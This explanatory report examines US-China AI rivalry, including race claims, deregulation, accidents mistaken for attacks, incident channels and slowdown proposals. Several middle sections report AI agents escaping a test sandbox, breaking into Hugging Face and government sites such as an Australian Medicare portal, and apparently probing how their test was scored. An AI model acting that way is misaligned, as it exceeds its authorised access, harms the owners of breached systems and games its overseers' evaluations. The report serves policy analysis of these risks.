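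These exchanges all concern access to technology. They show that each government responds to the other's restrictions, which is different from racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues warn that China might feel compelled to race if the American story of a race takes hold. They also point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which a country determined to win such a race would be unlikely to do.

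### Racing to remove rules

A belief in a race can also affect safety rules. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that governments have accepted a "Regulation Sacrifice", the idea that they must give up oversight of AI to stay ahead. In May 2025, for example, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Its supporters warned that the United States could otherwise lose to China, but the ban did not become law.

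Abiri rejects three assumptions behind the idea: that a lead gained by deregulating will last, that regulation slows innovation substantially, and that being faster makes a country safer. He disputes the first by citing a fall in the gap between American and Chinese models from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Percentage gaps of this kind mean little, but estimates in months support him better, since a lead of three to eight months is too short to justify giving up safeguards permanently.

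Abiri's case against the second assumption relies heavily on environmental law, where research has generally found that regulation has small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. AI rules might work differently, especially if they delay the release of models that are out of date within months. Against the third assumption, he argues that weaker oversight would make it easier for others to use AI for propaganda and biological weapons, and would eventually leave governments with systems they could not control. Weak American rules would create some of these dangers even if China were not racing.

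It is less certain that the deregulation is mutual. American politicians have cited China as a reason to avoid rules, though some may have wanted fewer rules anyway. Chinese regulators have kept much tighter control, and in 2023 they held back chatbots even though Chinese companies were already behind.

Samm Sacks, an American specialist in Chinese technology policy, has said that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 weakened the people in China who were arguing for safeguards. This is plausible, because an official who wants stricter rules has to explain why Chinese companies should accept costs that their American competitors do not. That became harder once Washington announced a race for dominance and promised to remove regulatory barriers.

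One expert's account cannot show how much difference the plan made, and Chinese policy was already shifting. In May 2025, two months before the plan appeared, China's cabinet left a general AI law out of its annual legislative programme, after listing one in 2023 and 2024. Advocates of safeguards also kept speaking out after the plan. The authorities published a new version of their AI safety framework in September 2025, and Qiushi printed its warning about human survival in November 2026. Drafts of Chinese rules from before and after July 2025 would be better evidence, particularly if officials had removed safety requirements and given American policy as the reason.

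## How could an AI accident be mistaken for an attack?

An AI accident could be mistaken for an attack because both can leave the same traces on a victim's computers. Suppose an American company's AI agent damages a network in China without anyone having told it to. Chinese officials have to decide quickly whether the damage was deliberate. They can see what happened but not why, so they are likely to fall back on what they already believe about the United States.

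In *Beyond the AI Race* (2026), a paper from Tsinghua University, Xiao Qian warned that a malfunction could look like a coordinated attack, and that officials would have less time to find out which it was because AI acts so fast. The paper describes no actual case. In the accidents of 2026, AI systems broke into places nobody had sent them, but there is no public evidence that Washington or Beijing has mistaken one of these intrusions for an attack by the other.

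### Intrusions that nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped onto the internet during a security test and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Hugging Face reported the break-in to the FBI without knowing who or what was behind it, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). On 16 July, Hugging Face published an account that described tens of thousands of automated actions. The public did not learn who was responsible until five days later, when OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own, as reported in Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026).

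The motive took longer to establish. Fortune reported that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test, but in August the testing organisation METR (2026) concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how OpenAI scored it. METR's investigators had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of their reasoning and actions, but some of the activity was missing from these records. There was also so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they considered often unreliable. A foreign government would have started without any of the transcripts.

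Similar incidents involving Anthropic also happened during security tests, but agents have tried to break into websites during routine work too. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that OpenAI's agents resorted to hacking government and university sites in May and June when they had trouble collecting ordinary data.

One of these agents, which OpenAI had asked to research medical spending, broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics on 19 June, according to official documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August but did not notify Australia until 10 September, 83 days after it happened. It emailed an address where members of the public report security flaws, and staff did not look at the email for almost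 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about the email nine days after OpenAI sent it.

Australia's security agencies had not noticed the intrusion themselves. Officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then dated the breach to 18 July, a month later than the documents did.

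Albanese complained to Sam Altman and said an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. His deputy stressed that nobody had asked the agent to break in. The government did not treat the breach as an American attack, but Australia is an ally, the data was not very sensitive, and OpenAI explained the breach before officials had discovered it.

China's main intelligence agency, the Ministry of State Security, has also treated one of these incidents as an accident. In September it described how OpenAI agents had taken over a German website for programmers and posted more than 10,000 messages, including tips for cheating on tests. According to Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (2026), the ministry presented this as a failure of AI safety and criticised the slow disclosure, but did not accuse the American government.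 This is reassuring, since the ministry's job is to look for foreign plots. It is less reassuring than it would be if the website had been Chinese or OpenAI's part in the incident had not already been public.

### If the victim were a Chinese power company

Suppose an American company is testing an agent that researches electricity use. A power company in Fujian, the Chinese province closest to Taiwan, refuses to give the agent some figures, so the agent breaks into the systems behind the company's public website. While copying files, it disables a server that helps balance the grid, and part of a city loses power. American warships happen to be exercising nearby.

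In the first few hours, the two governments and the company would know very different things.

| | Would probably know | Would probably not know |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | That an intruder had used rented American servers and worked faster than a person could | Whether anyone had ordered the intrusion, or whether the intruder was also in other networks |
| Washington | That it had not ordered an attack, once it had checked with its own agencies | That an American company's agent was responsible |
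| The company | That it was testing agents with access to the internet | That one of them had entered a Chinese network |

If Beijing asked for an explanation, Washington would probably deny involvement. The denial would be sincere, but a government that had launched a real attack would deny it too. If the company came forward a week later, Chinese officials might conclude that Washington had lied.

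Washington might not hear from the company any sooner than Beijing did. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that three American agencies published ten practices for handling rogue agents in October 2026, including how to report incidents, but that these are voluntary. The two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents. It would give Beijing somebody to call, but that person would still have to find out which company was responsible.

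Existing suspicion matters most when evidence is scarce. Suppose Chinese investigators believe from experience that 80% of intrusions like this one are deliberate. Evidence that fits an accident and an attack equally well would leave their estimate at 80%. If the intruder behaved clumsily, and clumsiness was twice as likely in an accident as in an attack, the estimate would fall only to 67%.

Chinese officials have some grounds for suspicion, because the United States also hacks foreign networks. American officials, who have found Volt Typhoon's hackers in their own country's networks, would be no more trusting if a Chinese AI agent accidentally caused a blackout in California. If either government retaliated, it could start the kind of spiral that Jervis described, even though neither had intended the accident.

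An accident in 1999 shows how hard it is to convince people that an attack was not deliberate. During NATO's war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington said that the CIA had relied on faulty maps and mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. Beijing rejected this explanation, crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in China, and many Chinese people still think the bombing was deliberate. But the two countries did not come close to war. Beijing suspended military contacts, Washington apologised and paid compensation, and relations recovered.

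Most computer intrusions cause much less trouble than that. Sulmeyer (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations, and also considers how AI could change this. If an agent only copied some files from a Chinese ministry, Beijing would probably protest and demand an explanation. A crisis is more likely if people die, or if the accident happens while both militaries are already on alert.

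### A simulated attack with no known culprit

RAND has tested how American officials might react to a cyberattack when they don't know who is responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the same two-hour exercise, with 50 players in all. They played the senior officials who advise the president on national security. Seventeen of the players were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts.

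At the start of the game, an attacker has hijacked self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. The players have to recommend a response without knowing who did it. A week later in the game, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading through networks around the world.

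The players' advice depended on whether they blamed China or a rogue AI. They said an attack by China would be an act of war, and the United States would have to act forcefully to prevent Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. They recognised that doing both would be very difficult. An American government that had mobilised against China would be badly placed to ask for its help a week later.

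Players also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action. But they found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening cyber defences and isolating data centres that might be compromised. In all four runs, they wanted a private line to Beijing about rogue AI.

The exercise is good evidence that officials would care a great deal about who was responsible, but weaker evidence of what a president would do. Smith and colleagues do not report how many players favoured each option, and nobody played the Chinese government. The organisers also told the players the truth after a week. A real government that had already retaliated might dismiss the same news as an excuse.

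### Accidents with military AI

An accident in a military system could leave even less time to think. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to decide whether to believe it. He reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning.

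AI could give an officer like Petrov better information, but also less time to question it. Military planning is already much faster, as the American targeting system used against Iran shows. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) warns that rivals will feel they have to match each other's speed, and that commanders may follow an AI's recommendation without waiting for a detailed analysis.

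CSET, a technology research centre at Georgetown University, describes two ways that faulty military AI could make a conflict worse. A badly trained system could give commanders false information and lead them to escalate without meaning to. Or a country might discover that someone had tampered with its AI, fear that it could no longer rely on its forces, and escalate deliberately because it thought war was about to begin. A rogue AI agent that got into a military network could cause the same fear by accident.

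Beijing recognises the general problem. Its 2021 position paper on military AI, quoted in Lonergan (2026), *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, listed "strategic miscalculation" among the risks. China and the United States have both said that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons, but that arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of machines may make people more likely to choose war. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that every nuclear power would keep humans in charge. They point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and think automation might appeal to weaker states that were losing ground.

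Two wargames have examined how AI could worsen a crisis over Taiwan. In one, run by the Hoover Institution in autumn 2025, American political staffers and China specialists played Chinese military leaders in a crisis involving an AI-enabled defensive system. The journalist Keating (2026), who took part, wrote in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* that the scenario reached the brink of all-out war. Because Americans played the Chinese leaders, the game is better evidence of what Americans expect from China than of what China would do.

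In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), teams of experts managed a simulated confrontation between an American carrier group and small Chinese militia vessels. The teams set rules for a new AI weapon, then had to plan a response after learning that it had not performed as intended. The researchers varied the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training and China's willingness to escalate, and gave language models the same choices. The models and the experts broadly agreed on the overall approach but differed on many individual actions, so a government should be wary of using a model to predict how people would react to such an accident.

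Language models may also be poor at recognising accidents. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models played rival nuclear states in 21 simulated crises. In 18 of them, the game made at least one move more aggressive than the player had intended. The models did not tell their opponents that the escalation was accidental, although the researchers had prompted them to consider doing so. After one accident, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 noticed that its opponent's signals were unreliable, but it attributed this to a tendency to escalate and did not consider a malfunction. A model advising an official in a real crisis might also overlook that possibility.

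### Would fear of falling behind lead to war?

An accident would be especially dangerous if one government already feared that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage. States have started preventive wars because they feared that a rival would soon be too strong. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments cannot count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Two countries could therefore go to war with each expecting to win. One of them might not know that a secret cyberattack had already weakened its forces.

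Suppose the rogue agent in the earlier example had disabled computers at a Chinese AI company instead of a power company. Chinese officials might remember that *Superintelligence Strategy* predicted countries would sabotage the AI projects of a rival that seemed close to dominance. They could easily mistake the accident for the start of a sabotage campaign.

There are good reasons to doubt that either country would start a war over AI. If James Fearon is right that nuclear forces could survive even superintelligence, a country that fell behind in AI could still deter an attack, so it would not need to strike while it still could. Rendall and colleagues add that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that cyberattacks might not destroy a rival's AI programme. They also find it hard to imagine a country bombing a nuclear power's data centres to stop an apparently harmless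 activity.

But Rendall and colleagues also think that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make leaders quicker to use force in a crisis. In 1962 the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they believe leaders might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion. They see Taiwan as a particular danger because the United States and China already dispute its status and the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

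Retaliation for an accident seems more likely than a planned attack on data centres, because leaders would only have to believe that the other side had attacked them. Before ordering a planned attack, they would have to believe that superintelligence was close, that it would be decisive and that bombing could stop it.

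## What would de-escalation involve, and what have the two governments tried?

De-escalation means deliberate steps that make a rivalry less tense or dangerous without ending it. For AI, these range from calmer language to an agreement to build powerful models more slowly. By December 2026 the United States and China had tried only the less demanding ones. They had held talks, endorsed human control of nuclear weapons, and agreed to set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither had agreed to limit what its companies build, and both had moved to tighten their controls on technology while the talks went on.

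Julian Gewirtz, who advised the Biden White House on China, and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought in September that little more was possible yet. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (2026), they wrote that the two countries weren't ready to slow down but "still have plenty to talk about".

### What the governments have put in writing

American and Chinese officials held their first talks specifically on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House later wrote that its delegation had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese foreign ministry wrote that its delegation had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. The two governments issued no joint statement and announced no second round.

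They did better in Lima that November, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Lonergan quotes this wording from the White House account, and the Chinese account included the same point. It is the clearest commitment on AI that both governments have written down, partly because they had to give up so little to make it, as neither had announced any plan to let a machine launch nuclear weapons.

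The Trump administration held no official AI dialogue with China until September 2026, according to a Reuters report cited by Asia Times (2026). In May, Trump and Xi had met in Beijing and agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", in the words of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Both governments adopted the phrase, but Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared their accounts and found that they meant different things by it. Washington emphasised business deals, while Beijing presented a doctrine for the whole relationship. Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance nonetheless credited the meeting with making talks on AI more pragmatic.

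The AI talks that followed were part of trade negotiations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, and the American side proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called the session the first AI dialogue under the countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This gave the talks a powerful sponsor on each side, but it also means a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt them.

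Trump and Xi met at the White House four days later. In a fact sheet that Lonergan quotes, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with another exchange "by November 2026", and a channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese foreign ministry also announced a dialogue, a November exchange and an incident channel, but called the subject AI, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which is hard to reconcile with the Chinese wording.

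Xi spoke mostly about principles. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), he said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths, "not guard against each other". He also said that AI must stay under human control and that the two countries should work together to prevent its misuse. A few days later, a ministry spokesman said China was willing to continue the dialogue but still wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for global rules, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

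It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. On 10 November Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there had been conversations "at a technical level" but there was nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). A week later the governments had still not given a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They may have counted the technical conversations Rubio mentioned, or the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, as the exchange. Neither government seems to have announced a separate session by early December.

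In Shenzhen, Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Catherine Thorbecke reported both statements in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives a different version of Trump's phrase and adds that the two men discussed superintelligence without defining it.

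At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting that day, Trump also opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi asked for cooperation on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). These positions are compatible, since two governments can agree on guardrails without a global regulator. But nobody has described the guardrails, so they can't yet reassure anyone. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

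### Proposals, from the easiest to the hardest

People who want the two governments to go further disagree about how far. The table lists the main proposals, starting with the least demanding.

| Step | What the other side would need to check | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Calmer language | Nothing, since speeches are public | Little change |
| Expert contacts | Who attends and what they share | Under way, despite travel restrictions |
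| Incident warnings | Whether warnings are prompt and honest | Agreed in principle, with no published rules |
| Shared safety research | Whether the methods also help to build stronger models | Under discussion among experts |
| Limits on military AI | Whether a person really makes the decision | In writing for nuclear weapons only |
| Looser technology restrictions | Where chips go and who uses them | Both governments moving the other way |
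| An agreed slowdown | How much computing power each company uses for training | No announced negotiations |

Calmer language could make officials slower to assume the worst about an ambiguous event. Alvin Wang Graylin, who has worked in technology in both countries for 35 years, wants Washington to think of AI as a new Space Race rather than an arms race. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, he points out that the original Space Race produced technology that benefited the whole economy. But it is an odd model for easing tensions, because it began with a Soviet launch that terrified Americans, and the same rockets could carry warheads.

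Both governments speak about AI in friendlier terms at summits than at home. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told an American television channel that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). A change of tone also commits a government to little, so it is weak evidence of that government's plans.

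Contacts between experts do more, because scientists can ask each other detailed questions and notice evasive answers. The Carnegie Endowment thinks these contacts help each country prevent accidents that could spill across borders and let each see more of what the other is doing, which may reduce the pressure to race. It thinks this matters far more at present than getting both countries to adopt the same safety measures.

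Kyle Chan of Brookings wants official talks as well as private ones, according to China Daily. When top leaders approve talks, Chinese experts know they may take part. They could also be more guarded, since people who speak with official approval usually keep to the official position. Holding both kinds of talks would make it easier to distinguish the experts' own views from that position.

### Warning each other about accidents

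An incident channel would let one government tell the other that an AI system had escaped human control and that nobody had ordered an attack. Bessent said in November that the two countries were setting up a direct line for prompt warnings about serious incidents (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). EconoTimes reports that neither government has said publicly who would staff the line, what would count as serious or what should happen after a warning. It cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

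Lonergan describes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other. They do not limit either country's AI or change which country is stronger, and nobody enforces them, so governments can easily accept or abandon them. Chan suggests beginning with "selective sharing", in which the governments discuss a few incidents, perhaps ones already in the news, before they negotiate what each must disclose.

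A government also can't pass on a warning it hasn't received. OpenAI took almost three months to report the Medicare breach to Australia. A channel to Beijing would have been useless during that time unless OpenAI had told Washington. The most valuable next step may therefore be a domestic rule requiring AI companies to report intrusions within hours.

Cold War agreements give some idea of what works. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war. That threshold was clear because a nuclear explosion is obvious. An equivalent for AI would be harder to write, because an agent inside a computer network may be difficult to notice.

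The hotline between Washington and Moscow, which carried written messages, proved useful during the Six-Day War in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty. American carrier aircraft flew towards the ship, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier why. Without the message, Soviet commanders might have thought that the United States was joining the war. Moscow could see the aircraft but not why they were flying, and an AI incident would create a similar problem.

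The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with smaller dangers. American and Soviet ships had been colliding and pointing guns at each other. The agreement set rules for such encounters, and naval officers from both sides met regularly to review what had gone wrong. By most accounts, dangerous encounters became less common, and the meetings continued through the tense early 1980s. Officers on both sides had a reason to make the rules work because they wanted their own crews to come home.

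China and the United States agreed to similar rules for ships and aircraft in 2014 and 2015, but these have worked less well. In 2023 the Pentagon reported that Chinese aircraft had made more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft over two years. Beijing objects to American surveillance flights near its coast and may want them to feel dangerous, in which case rules meant to prevent accidents are little help.

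Their military hotlines have also failed when Washington most wanted them. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot, and American diplomats spent hours trying to reach anyone in authority. After the speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing cancelled talks between senior commanders. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but China refused the call.

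Kurt Campbell, then the White House's Asia coordinator, complained in 2021 that calls on the military hotline had gone unanswered. One explanation is that Chinese officers can't say anything until the Party leadership has chosen a position. Another is that Beijing treats contact as a favour it can withdraw to show anger, and fears that a reliable hotline would encourage American forces to take more risks near China. In either case, China is least likely to answer in the first hours of a crisis, when officials know little about what has happened.

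An AI channel could partly avoid this problem, because the recipient can act on a warning without holding a conversation. If an American agent were loose in a Chinese power company's network, Washington could send a written message with the agent's internet addresses and instructions for blocking it. Chinese engineers could use the message even if their country's generals weren't ready to talk. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up centres, staffed around the clock, to exchange messages of this kind, including notices of missile launches. Routine use matters because staff who handle ordinary notices every week will recognise an unusual one.

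Chinese officials would still have to believe the message. It would be more convincing if it contained facts they could check on their own computers and arrived before they found the intruder themselves. The Soviet government lost trust after the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986 because it told nobody abroad until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later.

### Safety research

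Shared safety research could make an accident less likely. At a Brookings event in October, Sheehan suggested that researchers compare ways to estimate the risk of losing control of a model, and ways to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test, China Daily reports. He also suggested work on better sandboxes, the sealed computer environments in which developers test agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a sandbox, so American companies have as much to learn here as Chinese ones.

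The main objection to sharing safety methods with China is that they can also improve a product. Training models on human feedback began largely as safety research, and it helped turn language models into chatbots that people wanted to use. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) accepts that there is some truth in the reply that China would discover such methods anyway, but warns that even a few months' lead could matter if AI progress became much faster.

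RAND considers less technical subjects safer. Governments could discuss how companies should manage risk, or agree on "red lines", meaning abilities or behaviour that would make a model too dangerous. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, also thinks standards and guidelines are a more realistic subject than arms control. These talks would give away little, but they would do less for safety than a better sandbox. A reasonable compromise would be to share tests and methods of containment, but not training methods that make models more capable.

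### Limits on military use

The strongest claim about the Shenzhen talks came from Bessent, who said on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed to keep people involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and not to let AI act on its own in "major military actions". According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it would work.

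Bessent's two phrases also describe different rules. A drone could not choose and attack a target by itself if a human must be involved in any military decision, but it could if the rule covers only major actions. A country that had heard the stricter version might accuse the other of cheating when the other believed it was following the rule.

Even defining human involvement is hard. Planners using the American targeting system against Iran selected a target about every 86 seconds on average. An officer who approves each suggestion at that speed is involved but may not be deciding much. Nobody outside an army can see how long its officers think about each target, and no army is likely to let a rival inspect its targeting software.

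The nuclear pledge has a better chance of lasting without inspections than a similar pledge on drones would, because both governments want to keep it anyway. No leader gains much from letting a machine start a nuclear war. But an army that waits for human approval before its drones attack may lose to one that doesn't, so each side would be strongly tempted to cheat.

### Chips and other restrictions

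Looser technology restrictions would remove one of China's main grievances. Paul Triolo argues in The Cairo Review that American controls risk a conflict with China and have held up work on an international framework for AI safety. Graylin would keep controls aimed at military uses and at biological, nuclear and similar weapons, but drop the attempt to stop China from developing any frontier AI. He says the broader controls can't be enforced and encourage China to replace American technology, but he concedes that they serve real security purposes and could buy time if war broke out.

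Amodei and much of the American government want the opposite, and their reasons depend on how dangerous they think a Chinese lead would be. Graylin weakens his case by estimating that Chinese models were only two to three months behind, which is at the short end of the range the evidence supports. His point about substitution is stronger, because many Chinese customers have moved to Huawei.

Selling more chips might win less goodwill than Graylin hopes, since Beijing limited imports the last time Washington allowed more sales. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip they could license. Because Beijing fears another cut-off, it would value a concession more if it were hard to reverse, such as a supply agreement lasting several years. But opponents of the concession would worry most about how hard it was to reverse.

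### An agreed slowdown

An agreed slowdown would give researchers in both countries more time to learn how to control advanced AI. Amodei wants one eventually, after American companies and then democratic countries have accepted limits. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, argued that the two governments should start sooner, by using the September dialogue to share their fears of losing control of AI and to begin discussing how to moderate the speed of development, though it didn't expect a treaty.

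President Trump opposes slowing AI development, and Beijing has not offered to slow down. Lewis told the Brookings audience that arms control was not a suitable framework at this stage because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data negotiators would need.

Two treaties from 1972 show why the data matter. One limited American and Soviet long-range missiles, and each side could count the other's launchers from space. The other banned biological weapons but had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly kept making the weapons, as the deaths in Sverdlovsk eventually revealed.

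AI falls between the two. Satellites can find a large data centre and estimate its power supply, but they can't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need access to the building or to reliable records from the chips. They would also have to look for computing power that companies rent abroad. A limit that was strict enough one year might be too loose the next, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power.

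The most ambitious proposal, published in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, would have the two countries build advanced AI in a joint laboratory. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into an American version and a Chinese one. The countries would also divide the computing power for running them roughly equally, so that neither could run far more copies than the other. This would remove much of the reason to race. But the United States has far more computing power than China, so it would give up an enormous advantage in exchange for a promise of safety.

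### If China won't slow down, can America?

Derek Thompson often hears an argument that makes all this seem pointless. He sets it out in four steps:

- America must slow down before it builds AI that escapes human control.
- America can't slow down unless China does.
- China won't slow down.
- So America can't slow down.

The argument that Americans are heading for a disaster they can foresee but can't avoid depends on two doubtful claims about what the two countries can and will do.

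The American company Anthropic has already slowed down, though no incident forced it to and no Chinese company promised anything in return. On 30 November, Amodei announced in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. In early December, the best Chinese open-weight model trailed Anthropic's by 93 days, more than twice as long as six weeks.

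The delay is much weaker evidence against the claim that America can't slow down by enough to matter. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, and its American competitors carried on. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A pause of several years would be different, because it would last far longer than the American lead.

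America has some room to slow down alone. It could use several months of its lead for safety work and still be level with China or ahead. It might have more room than that, since Chinese companies that learn from American models would have less to copy. An American company that wanted to pause would have to worry about its American rivals before Chinese ones. A law that slowed all American companies equally could solve that problem without Beijing's cooperation.

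How much a country would risk by slowing down for longer depends on what the winner of the race would get. Sheehan told Thompson that the prisoner's dilemma between the countries is real, but he doubts that superintelligence would give China a decisive advantage. He said nuclear specialists find that idea very hard to accept. Bessent has said that if America loses AI to China, "it's all over". That would make even a small chance of losing the lead a reason to hurry. But if Sheehan is right, a country that fell behind could still defend itself and catch up later.

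Some evidence supports the prediction that China won't slow down. Thompson cites a leaked transcript of a May 2026 meeting with investors, which showed DeepSeek's founder devoted to building AGI. He also reports that Chinese researchers are publishing more papers on AI that could direct its own improvement. The foreign ministry has talked about keeping AI under control but has not said that China would slow down. Even Qiushi, when it warned about human survival, did not recommend slowing down.

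The Chinese government can slow its companies down when it wants to. It held back their chatbots in 2023 to control what chatbots tell people, and it has limited their purchases of Nvidia chips to protect Chinese chipmakers. Neither proves that it would act to prevent a disaster, but they do show that a refusal to slow down would be a choice that a few leaders could reverse. The Communist Party's main newspaper has published Zeng Yi's case for going slowly, which would be unlikely if those leaders considered the idea unthinkable.

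No American government has tested the prediction by making an offer. The proposal that Chinese officials heard most about in 2026 combined a slowdown with measures to widen America's lead, which gave them good reason to dislike it. The Center for American Progress concluded that it would be "far more foolish not to test that opening" than to try and fail. A serious test would ask Beijing to match a specific limit that inspectors could check, such as a cap on the size of training runs, and would offer something in return.

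An official in Beijing could make the same argument, saying that China must be careful, that caution is too risky unless America is careful too, and that an American president has already rejected a slowdown. If both governments accept this reasoning, each will make the other's prediction come true, and neither will learn how the other would have responded to restraint.

Another article in Lawfare argues that the two countries should race less if they are neck and neck. A close race makes an agreement more valuable, because neither side can expect to win safely, but it also makes it harder for either side to begin holding back alone. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a rival close behind takes fewer precautions, so Washington may find it easier to propose limits while it still leads by several months.

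### Would talks buy time for China?

Before the September summit, the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, urged Washington to avoid strategic concessions. Many critics of talks share this concern and fear that China would use negotiations to delay American action while Chinese companies caught up. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators were suspicious too, and thought Washington had asked for the talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the advantage.

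A country can use talks to gain time only if they make the other side wait. The 2026 dialogue did not delay the United States. The Commerce Department tightened its chip rules on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, and American companies kept training and releasing models throughout. An incident channel would not delay American companies either, and it would protect Americans from a misunderstanding whether or not China was acting in good faith.

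The objection is stronger against a long slowdown. China's biggest weakness is its shortage of advanced chips, and Huawei will probably make many more by 2030. If both countries stopped training larger models for four years but kept building chip factories and data centres, China could be in a much better position when training resumed. The United States would have used its lead to gain time for safety research, but that would also have given Huawei time to increase chip production.

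Negotiators could reduce this risk by limiting total computing power as well as training, or by agreeing to short pauses that each side had to renew. Washington could also keep its chip controls until inspectors began work in Chinese data centres. Beijing would probably call that containment, and it would have to decide whether to accept a limit on its own AI in exchange for one on American AI.
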